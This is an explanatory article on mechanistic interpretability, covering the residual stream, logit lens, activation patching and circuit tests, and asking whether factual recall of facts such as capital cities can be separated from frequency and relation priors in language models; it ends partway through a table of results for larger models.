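# Fact-retrieval circuits in language models, and whether factual recall can be separated from statistical priors

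## What happens inside a language model when it completes a factual sentence?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. Nobody enters facts by hand, but a trained model will still complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The weights may hold an association between a subject (France), a relation (has capital) and an object (Paris), which the network retrieves to complete the sentence. Or the model may give "Paris" a high probability just because the word is common, either in general or after "capital of". Both mechanisms could contribute to the same answer.

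Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside neural networks. Some studies in this field trace the retrieval of facts to particular parts of the network, while others find parts that push predictions toward frequent words. Whether researchers can separate factual recall from the preference for frequent words depends on what those parts are and what can be measured about them.

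### Tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers, which process text as tokens, or chunks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). For simplicity, this section treats "The capital of France is" as five tokens at five positions.

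The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (48 in that model), each of which adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The model's components read from the stream, compute something, and add the result to it, while the stream itself does no processing.

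Each position has its own stream and can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model makes a prediction at all five positions, and the prediction for the word after "is" comes from the stream at "is". That stream begins as the embedding of "is" and contains nothing about France. If the answer depends on France, information has to move from "France" to "is" by the end of the last layer. The architecture doesn't determine what information moves. The stream at "France" can already draw on "The capital of", so the network could work out "Paris" there and move the result to "is", or it could move "France" and convert it to "Paris" at "is".

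### Attention heads and MLP layers

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Every layer has several of them, and the usual labels give layer and number, so that L9H8 is head 8 in layer 9. For the current position $i$, a head first computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors it finds there:

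$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $d$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrix $W_{QK}$ (query-key) determines where the head attends, by comparing the vector at "is" with the vectors at "France" and all the other positions. The matrix $W_{OV}$ (output-value) determines what the head writes once it has attended there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable. A head at "is" with nearly all its weight on "France" might write a vector that favours "Paris", one that favours "French", or one that no later component uses. Attention patterns show only where a head attends, which is one reason researchers generally distrust raw attention weights as explanations, as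 Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Its first matrix compares the stream with a large number of patterns, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A nonlinear function then sets how strongly each of these units, or neurons, responds, and every neuron $u$ contributes a fixed output vector $w_u$ in proportion to its response $n_u$:

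$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u(x)\, w_u$$

Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of this formula as a key-value memory, with the patterns as keys and the output vectors as values. In factual recall, a key would be something like "France, in a sentence about capitals" and its value a push toward "Paris". Real neurons are seldom that tidy, and many respond to several unrelated things.

Putting the pieces together, one layer does this to the vector at each position:

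$$\text{new vector} = \text{old vector} + \text{head outputs} + \text{MLP output}$$

In the standard design the MLP reads the stream after the heads of the same layer have written to it.

### From the last vector to "Paris"

Apply that update through every layer and the final vector at "is" turns out to be a plain sum: the embedding of "is", plus everything that every head and MLP layer wrote at that position. To get a prediction, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

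$$\mathrm{logit}(w) = x_{\text{final}} \cdot u_w, \qquad p(w) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{logit}(w)}}{\sum_{v} e^{\mathrm{logit}(v)}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Probabilities are a poor measure of how much each component contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to one token's logit can raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability.

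The final vector is a sum of component outputs, and a dot product distributes over a sum, so the logit of "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each component. Direct logit attribution uses these terms as the components' scores. Each score is the dot product of the component's output at "is" and the unembedding vector for "Paris". To explain why the model scores "Paris" above "Rome", the "Paris" vector is replaced by the "Paris" vector minus the "Rome" vector.

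One term in this sum, the embedding of "is", can't be recall, because it goes straight to the unembedding and contributes the same thing whether the sentence is about France or Peru. Elhage and colleagues show that this direct path can only affect bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which (their example is "Obama" after "Barack"). Every other term could in principle mix a stored fact with a statistical pattern in the language.

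The terms in this sum are not strictly independent, because before the unembedding the model rescales the whole vector by a factor that depends on all the components together. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) handles this in the usual way, by fixing the factor at its value in the actual run, which makes the sum exact for that run. A more serious limit is that the method measures only a component's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later components. A head that brings information about France to the "is" position for a later MLP layer to convert may score close to zero, even if the model would fail without it.

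The logit lens takes the partial sum in the residual stream at a middle layer, converts it to logits as if it were the final vector, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on GPT-2. In that model, early layers often gave nonsense, later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then moved closer to the model's final answer.

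The same post gives an example of what the lens misses. GPT-2 correctly repeats the word "plasma" at the end of a passage that used it earlier, but "plasma" ranks low at that position until the very last layers. The information must have been in the network all along, in a form that the unembedding doesn't pick up. On some models, the lens hardly works at all. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on their example text, and trained a small correction for each layer that did better. The choice of lens matters when looking for statistical priors because, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the corrected lens ranks very frequent words highest in early layers, while the plain logit lens does not.

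Even when the lens gives a clear reading, it shows only which way the vector points at that layer. If "Paris" tops the list at layer 20, later layers may still overwrite it or never use it. Finding out what the model uses requires changing the computation and seeing what happens.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes a component's output to measure how much worse the prediction gets. Researchers may replace the output with zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. Zeros are the crudest choice because the rest of the network may never receive a vector of zeros in normal use. Ablation also removes everything the component does, so if "Paris" loses probability after researchers ablate a head, that head may have carried the fact or the information that the text is in English.

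Activation patching selectively replaces an activation from one run of a model with its value from another. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a clean prompt, "The capital of France is", and a corrupted one, "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on both and saves the internal activations. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites one activation, such as the output of one head at "is", with its clean value, and lets the rest of the network recompute from there. If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that head's output carried information that distinguishes the two countries.

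A common way to score the shift, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses in a study of how models count letters, is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. The measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

| Run (invented numbers) | "Paris" logit | "Rome" logit | Difference | Recovery |
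|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: France | 16 | 12 | +4 | 1 |
| Corrupted: Italy | 11 | 17 | −6 | 0 |
| Italy, with one head's output from the France run | 13 | 15 | −2 | 0.4 |

The patch moves the difference from −6 to −2, which is 4 out of a possible 10, or a recovery of 0.4. The model still answers "Rome", so a researcher who counted only right and wrong answers would have recorded no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because it captures partial effects like this one, but they warn that it can mislead. If the patch had left "Paris" at 11 and lowered "Rome" to 13, recovery would again be 0.4, even though "Paris" would be no more likely relative to the thousands of other tokens. It is therefore useful to look at the two logits separately as well.

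Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Suppose that putting the head's Italy output into the France run lowers the difference from +4 to +3 (also invented numbers). Restoring the head closes 40% of the gap between the runs, while breaking it produces only 10% of that gap. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this asymmetry with logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, breaking one does little because the other still works, while restoring one has a visible effect. If the answer needs both, restoring only one does nothing, while breaking either one has a visible effect.

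The "either is enough" case occurs in real models, and it complicates ablation too. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, a later attention layer increased its own contribution and partly compensated. Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair across model sizes and families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), though the repair was incomplete. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was not contributing.

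Activation patching results can change with the kind of corruption and with the metric, as Zhang and Nanda report in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They also depend on which prompts are compared, because patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" both call for a capital city, so a component that raises all capitals equally adds as much to "Rome" as to "Paris" and does not affect the score. Finding it requires a different pair, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

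### What counts as a circuit

Suppose a study finds that an MLP layer at "France", a head that attends from "is" to "France", and a later MLP layer at "is" all matter for the answer. These components and the connections between them would make up a candidate circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose parts jointly contribute to some behaviour. The nodes are components, or smaller units inside them, and the edges are the flow of information between nodes.

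The standard tests are whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers keep the circuit intact and replace all activations outside it with those from a corrupted run. The necessity test needs a control, because removing any sizeable part of a network will damage performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the damage with that from removing a random set of other components, matched in number and type. Even a circuit that passes may be one the model needs for many different tasks.

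In practice, circuits pass these tests only to a degree. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. A circuit that passes is not necessarily the smallest one that would work. Some attention heads consistently work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can seem to recover full performance while missing half of the components that help.

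It is easy to read too much into sufficiency when patching a single activation. Overwriting the whole stream at "is" after the last layer fully restores "Paris", but this doesn't show where the network retrieved the answer, because that vector already includes the work of every earlier layer. The test for a full circuit has a subtler version of this problem. When the corrupted prompt is about Italy, everything outside the circuit still processes a sentence about a capital, so it still contributes whatever France and Italy have in common. A circuit can therefore pass as sufficient for preferring "Paris" to "Rome" even if the general push toward capital cities comes from elsewhere in the model.

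## What is a statistical prior, what is recall, and what would show that they are separate?

A statistical prior is a tendency toward certain answers that a model would have even without the stored fact, because of regularities in its training text. There are several kinds, including the general tendency toward capital cities, which patching between France and Italy can't detect. Exact recall means the answer depends on a stored association between the specific subject, relation and object. A correct answer alone doesn't show which of the two produced it.

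### Kinds of prior

The token-frequency prior favours tokens that are common in the training text as a whole, whatever the prompt. For example, it favours "the" over "Ouagadougou". The generic-continuation prior depends on the last few tokens. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model may give some probability to "the" because "in the" is a common pair.

The relation prior is a tendency to predict objects that are common for a relation, whatever the subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting "London" after "Adam Doe was born in". A surface-cue prior comes from the form of the subject's name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais and Italian as that of Daniel Ceccaldi, though both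 were French speakers. Because "Jean" is a typical French name, the correct answer about Marais is poor evidence that BERT had stored anything about him.

Co-occurrence is harder to classify as a prior or as recall. It measures how often a subject and an object appear near each other, whatever relation the text states. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical model that answers "Toronto" when asked for the capital of Canada because the two names often appear in the same document. This association is specific to Canada, so it isn't a general preference for some cities over others. A network may store it in much the same way as a fact, but the association doesn't specify how Canada and Toronto are related.

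### Why frequency is ambiguous

A model trained on text that often mentions Paris may guess "Paris" because the word is common. But that text also often states that Paris is the capital of France, so the model gets more training on the fact itself. We would therefore expect better performance on frequent facts whether the model is recalling them or guessing.

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched several training datasets for documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The number of documents that mention only one of the two entities also predicted accuracy overall, but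 not among questions whose entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. The popularity of the answer alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so the link between document count and accuracy is probably causal. But deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence removes the statements of where Dante was born along with every other joint mention. When the researchers read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the original model had learned the fact or the co-occurrence.

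*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used the subject's Wikipedia page views instead, with 14,000 questions about 16 relations. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for a 6-billion-parameter model and only 19% for GPT-3, which did much better on popular subjects. But on questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and barely changed with popularity. The paper attributes this to clues in the names. Accuracy that doesn't depend on frequency may therefore be a sign of guessing rather than of unusually solid recall.

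The choice of frequency measure also matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often an entity appears from how often a particular name for it appears. Both frequencies correlate with accuracy in Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, but the entity's frequency correlates more strongly.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested separately how the frequency of the subject and the frequency of a rival answer affect a model's response. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. Models gave the memorised answer, here Warsaw, more often when the country was frequent in the training text. They also repeated the false city less often when that city was frequent. A plain token-frequency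 prior favours common city names, so it should have made models repeat a frequent city more often.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the test on 31 models and found the effect of the country's frequency in only 17. The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which perhaps mention even obscure countries often enough that frequency stops mattering. Alternatively, the public word counts used in the replication may not match Qwen's private training data.

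Frequency still matters in other recent tests. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token), they fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} N + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variance. But a topic with more published works also has more references to choose from, and the fit doesn't separate that from repetition.

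### Splitting a prediction in two

A little algebra isolates the relation prior. Let $P(o \mid s,r)$ be the probability a model gives to object $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$, and let $P(o \mid r)$ be its probability when the subject is left open. Then

$$\log P(o \mid s,r) = \log P(o \mid r) + \log \frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid r)}$$

This holds for any positive probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how the network works. The log ratio at the end measures how much naming the subject raises the object's probability.

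For example, Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991, but Lagos is still the larger and better-known city. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Object (invented numbers) | Probability with Nigeria named | Relation prior | Log of relation prior | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | 0.35 | 0.005 | −5.30 | 4.25 |
| Abuja | 0.20 | 0.0005 | −7.60 | 5.99 |

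The model's top answer for the capital of Nigeria is Lagos, which is wrong. Yet naming Nigeria makes Lagos 70 times as likely and Abuja, the correct answer, 400 times as likely. In natural logs, that difference favours Abuja by 1.74, but the relation prior favours Lagos by 2.30, so Lagos stays ahead by 0.56. An accuracy test would count the fact as missing, even though naming Nigeria raises the probability of the right answer by a larger factor than that of the wrong one.

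The log ratio removes the relation prior but not the effect of subject-object co-occurrence, so a high ratio is not enough to show recall. If "Abuja" often appears near "Nigeria" in news reports, its log ratio will be high even if the model has stored nothing about capitals. The ratio also doesn't remove the effect of surface cues, because they too come from the subject.

The relation prior is itself awkward to measure. BERT can process a sentence with the subject blanked out, but most current models read from left to right and have no natural blank. One option is to average over subjects:

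$$P(o \mid r) = \sum_s P(s \mid r)\, P(o \mid s,r)$$

If the average weights roughly 200 countries equally, a model that gets every capital right will have a "prior" of about 0.005 for each capital, calculated entirely from answers it may have recalled. Weighting countries by how often they appear in text would give a different prior.

The ratio is also unstable for unlikely objects. An object whose probability rises from one in 100 million to one in 100,000 has a log ratio of 6.9, which is higher than Abuja's. Ranking answers by this ratio therefore requires a probability cutoff.

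### When the prior and the fact disagree

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured BERT's relation prior by blanking out the subject as well as the object, as in "blank was born in blank". For more than half of the 41 relations, these subjectless predictions correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's answers when the subject was included. They also built a version of LAMA, the standard benchmark at the time, in which every object of a relation was equally common. BERT's accuracy was 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new version. BERT gave one of its five most frequent answers for each relation on 52% of the new questions, although the five most common correct answers were right for only 8% of them.

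Cao and colleagues concluded that earlier scores mostly reflected how well a prompt's bias fitted the dataset. The prompt "was born in" scored 40% on questions about where people worked, while "used to work in" scored 11%. But their figures are also consistent with BERT using something besides the relation prior. Always giving the most common answer would score about 22% on LAMA and under 2% on the new version. BERT beat that strategy by 8 points on LAMA and by nearly 15 on the new version.

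Names account for some of what is left. Poerner and colleagues removed the LAMA questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as Apple for the Apple Watch, and then those where BERT associated a person's name with the right answer. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. When they replaced each name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, removing the same questions lowered the score only from 29.1% to 28.2%. That vector brings in outside knowledge, so the comparison is better evidence of BERT's dependence on names than of what BERT had stored.

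Kang and Choi studied co-occurrence in a left-to-right model, GPT-J 6B. It completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 training documents, rather than Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744. In 38% of the model's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did. This rose to 95% where the right answer was rarest, partly because almost any other answer appears with the subject more often in those cases. Choosing the object that co-occurs most with the subject, from the objects that fit the relation, got about 60% of the facts right, which was as good as GPT-J. A correct answer on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence.

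The models in these studies learned from uncontrolled web text. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models from scratch on synthetic statements. Pairs of statements shared most of their tokens but had different endings, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". One statement in each pair was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The paper measured how often a model gave the popular ending to the rarer prompt, relative to how often it gave that ending to the more common prompt. This relative error rate, which the paper uses to measure "knowledge overshadowing", rose linearly with the logarithm of the popularity ratio, although the training data contained no false statements. In terms of the decomposition, the log ratio for the distinguishing word shrinks toward zero, and the model gives the ending most likely to follow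 the shared words.

Overshadowing also increased with model size, which is hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models had better recall. The results may differ because the synthetic experiments used very little text. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a follow-up, treats the amount of training text as another factor.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses the log ratio directly. They mask the word they suspect has too little effect on the model's output, run the model again, and subtract the new log probabilities from the original ones. They exclude tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability, which deals with the problem of unlikely objects. The method raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 8.5% to 26.8% on one benchmark where a passage contradicts what the model has memorised.

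Newer models do seem to store many facts that they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. It counts the fact as recalled if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular. Without step-by-step reasoning, it recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. Popularity thus affected recall much more than encoding. Competition from a more popular rival answer, like Lagos in the invented example, could produce this pattern, but the study didn't test for this. The passage may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that it couldn't guess from context.

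### What separation could mean

Behaviour alone can't show where in the network a prior or a fact comes from. In the simplest arrangement, they would come from different components. Some attention heads and MLP layers would raise the probability of well-known cities, others would retrieve what the model has stored about Nigeria, and researchers could ablate one group without affecting the other.

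A single component could also do both jobs but write its contributions in different directions. If a unit vector $u$ marks the direction of the prior in a head's output $v$, then

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

removes the prior from that output. It leaves the fact intact only if the fact has no part along $u$.

Separation in the weights is a different claim, because weights are fixed while outputs change with the prompt. Researchers might split one weight matrix into a part that holds specific facts and a part that holds general patterns, then delete either one. Finally, priors and facts could be separate in time, meaning that they are learned at different times. A network might learn which cities are common long before it learns which country each belongs to, and still store both in the same weights.

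### Double dissociation and transfer

If ablating an attention head destroys a model's recall of capitals but leaves its relation prior intact, the head may hold facts, or facts about single countries may just be more fragile than a broad preference for famous cities. In the second case, damage almost anywhere would hurt recall first. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, and they look for a double dissociation. In a language model, that means finding one intervention that damages recall but spares the prior and another that does the reverse, because fragility can't explain both results.

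In the Nigeria example, removing recall alone would bring both log ratios to zero (assuming they reflect nothing else), leaving Lagos ahead of Abuja by ten to one, as in the relation prior. Removing the relation prior alone would leave the log ratios as they are, and Abuja would lead by nearly six to one. A test therefore has to measure both quantities after each intervention. A rise in correct answers isn't enough, because Abuja can overtake Lagos for many reasons.

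Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, come close to this design. They trained existing models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One set of texts stated the facts outright, and the other implied them, for example by giving several cities a colour and then saying which colour the capital had, so that the right city didn't stand out by co-occurrence. After training on the plain statements, Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly but only 39% of questions that combined two facts. After training on the indirect texts, it answered 92.5% of the combined questions correctly. Models trained on the plain statements also gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not".

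The researchers then reset the newly trained weights layer by layer. After training on the plain statements, simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. Zhang, Li and Wu take this to mean that co-occurrence and factual association occupy different layers. The dissociation runs in both directions, but it is between two kinds of question, which also differ in format. The result concerns facts added after the main training, and it doesn't test the relation prior.

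The separation must also hold for facts that weren't used to find it. A direction or a set of heads chosen using 100 capitals may work only for those capitals, so researchers need to test it on other subjects, and preferably other relations. An intervention tuned on France can't supply the capital of Nigeria, but if it removes the relation prior for France, it should also remove it for Nigeria.

Kang and Choi's attempt to reduce co-occurrence bias failed such a test. They fine-tuned GPT-J on a dataset without the facts that had the highest co-occurrence, and compared it with a model fine-tuned after random removals. The first model did better on rare facts from the original training set and worse on frequent ones, but the two models hardly differed on unseen facts. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with an attention head they had selected using capitals. Turning it down switched most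 answers on that task from the memorised city to the one in the prompt, but they warn that the mechanism doesn't necessarily generalise.

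## Which attention heads and layers retrieve a country's capital?

Capital cities are a popular test of factual recall because a country normally has just one, and even small models can recall many of them. The logit lens shows the answer forming in two steps. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, one solved example and then asked for the capital of Poland. At the last position, "Poland" became the top-ranked token first, and "Warsaw" replaced it from layer 19. The paper compares this to a program that fetches an argument X and then applies a function, get_capital(X).

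Merullo and colleagues attribute the second step to the MLP layers. They took the vector that a late MLP layer adds when the model's prediction changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and inserted it while the model processed nonsense text involving a different country. The vector sometimes turned that country into its own capital, such as China into Beijing, whereas a vector that simply meant "Warsaw" should have produced "Warsaw" again.

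This kind of arithmetic is familiar from word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, where the step from Poland to Warsaw is roughly the same as that from China to Beijing. The blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* estimates how much of that step is shared across countries in a language model's token embeddings. The average difference between countries and capitals explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. So there is a common direction from countries to capitals, but most of the difference between France and Paris is specific to that pair.

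Merullo and colleagues studied models with up to 176 billion parameters. The effect was weak in GPT-J and appeared only for relations that pair each subject with one object. They also found that removing MLP layers damaged recall far more than it damaged copying an answer already in the prompt.

### Carrying the country to the last position

An MLP layer at the last position can turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" only after some component has moved "Poland" there. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for that component in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They made 225 prompts by combining 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", with 15 countries, this time without a solved example.

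They mainly used path patching, a version of activation patching that tests one route through the network while keeping everything off that route at its original values. They replaced a head's output at the last position with its average over all the prompts, let the change reach the final vector, and measured how far the capital's logit fell. Averaging preserves what the prompts share, so this method identifies heads that carry information specific to the country. L9H8 and L10H0 had the largest positive effects.

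Both heads attend mainly to the country's name. The more they attend to it, the more their output points toward that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. Lv and colleagues conclude that the two heads copy the country to the last position. They may copy more than the name, though. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, a later study that builds on the get_capital(X) idea, distinguishes heads that carry a word's meaning from heads that carry its spelling.

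L9H8 also does part of the conversion from country to capital. When Lv and colleagues multiplied the vector at the country's position by this head's output-value matrix, the five highest-scoring tokens included correct capitals. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's raw embedding, before any layer had processed it. The matrix therefore holds some associations between countries and capitals. L10H0 does not do this conversion, and it is active on many tasks, including some that require only copying from the prompt. L9H8 is more specialised and was inactive when the task was to name the company that had developed a product.

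Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lowered the capital's score. But blocking them raised that score only slightly, and the clearer change was that the country's name partly recovered in layer 10. These heads seem mainly to suppress "France" once it has arrived, which would help stop the model from completing the sentence with the country itself.

It is still unclear how these heads come to respond to a request for a capital. Lv and colleagues tried to trace the information back and found only weak contributions from many scattered heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on the order of events. In experiments on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, they stopped the last position from attending to particular words. Blocking attention to the relation hurt performance when done in the early and middle layers, while blocking attention to the subject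 hurt it in the layers after that, so the last position apparently receives the relation first. The prompts also contained a false capital, so the order may differ in a plain sentence.

### What the MLP layers add

In GPT-2 small, the country is still ahead of the capital at the end of layer 9. The order reverses in layer 10, and the reversal happens at the MLP layer, MLP10. Yet when Lv and colleagues read MLP10's own output through the logit lens, both words had a probability of about zero. To see what the MLP layers were adding, they fitted a linear regression for each layer:

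$$\tilde{m} = b + \sum_{h=0}^{11} w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r$$

Here $\tilde{m}$ is an estimate of the MLP's output at the last position, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, and $r$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The weights $w$ are single numbers and the intercept $b$ is a vector, all of them the same for every prompt. A positive weight means the MLP adds more of what a head wrote, and a negative weight means it cancels some of it.

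The paper describes MLP9 as amplifying L9H8 because that head has the highest weight in layer 9, but the weight is only 0.08. The residual stream already contains the head's output once, so MLP9 raises it to 1.08 times its original strength. The same regression gives negative weights to ten of the other eleven heads, the most negative being −0.64 for L9H11. If L9H8 stands out after MLP9, that is mostly because the other heads' outputs have shrunk.

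The intercept is the important term in layer 10. Lv and colleagues projected MLP10's output onto the plane containing the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital, then measured the cosine similarity between the projection and the direction from country to capital. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.361 for the whole output and 0.946 for the intercept alone. They conclude that the intercept turns the stream away from "France" and toward "Paris".

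The projection makes these figures look stronger than they are. It keeps only two of the stream's 768 dimensions and doesn't show how much of the intercept lies in that plane. Within a plane, a randomly oriented vector has a cosine of at least 0.946 with a given direction about one time in ten, and of at least 0.361 nearly four times in ten. Before projection, MLP10's output is almost at right angles to both words, with a cosine of 0.048 for the country and 0.034 for the capital. The stream it joins already points nearly as much toward the capital (0.197) as toward the country (0.213), so a small change is enough to reverse their order.

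Calling this step the retrieval of a fact has a more basic problem. The intercept is the same vector for France as for Japan, so it can't contain the information that France goes with Paris. It can only make capitals more likely and country names less likely in general, as a relation prior would. On this decomposition, the part of MLP10 that best fits get_capital(X) would belong with the prior, and the information specific to France would have to come from the vector that the heads bring in, the associations in L9H8's weights, and the way the model's vectors for France and Paris align.

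MLP10 may also add something specific to each country that the regression misses. When Lv and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs with the regression's estimates, the capital's average logit changed by only 0.07. But the prompts are so alike that a single intercept can account for much of what an MLP layer does. The paper reports an error of 0.98% in layer 10, calculated as a root mean square divided by the length of the whole output vector. If the mean is taken over the 768 coordinates, as is standard, the estimate is off by about 27% of that length, so it could miss plenty of information about France.

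The choice of countries is also a problem. All 15 are well known, and in 11 of them the capital is also the largest city (the exceptions are China, the United States, Canada and Australia). A circuit that retrieved each country's most famous city would do well on this dataset without representing the relation "has capital".

### Other wordings and larger models

When Lv and colleagues changed the wording to "France's capital is", the same two heads mattered and the intercept's cosine was 0.944. But after layer 9, the country's probability was only about 5% with the new prompts, while it could reach 50% with the original ones, and "located" became the top token on almost every new prompt. Adding solved examples removed this difference. The examples also made the country and capital appear a layer earlier, with help from a head that attends to the capital in the example, perhaps because the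 example shows that the answer should be a city's name.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in larger models from three families. The cosines below are between the projected intercept and the direction from country to capital.

| Model | Layer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 medium | 15 | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 large | 27 | 0.821 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 0.882 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 0.772 |
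| OPT-1.3B (England only) | 20 | 0.1 |

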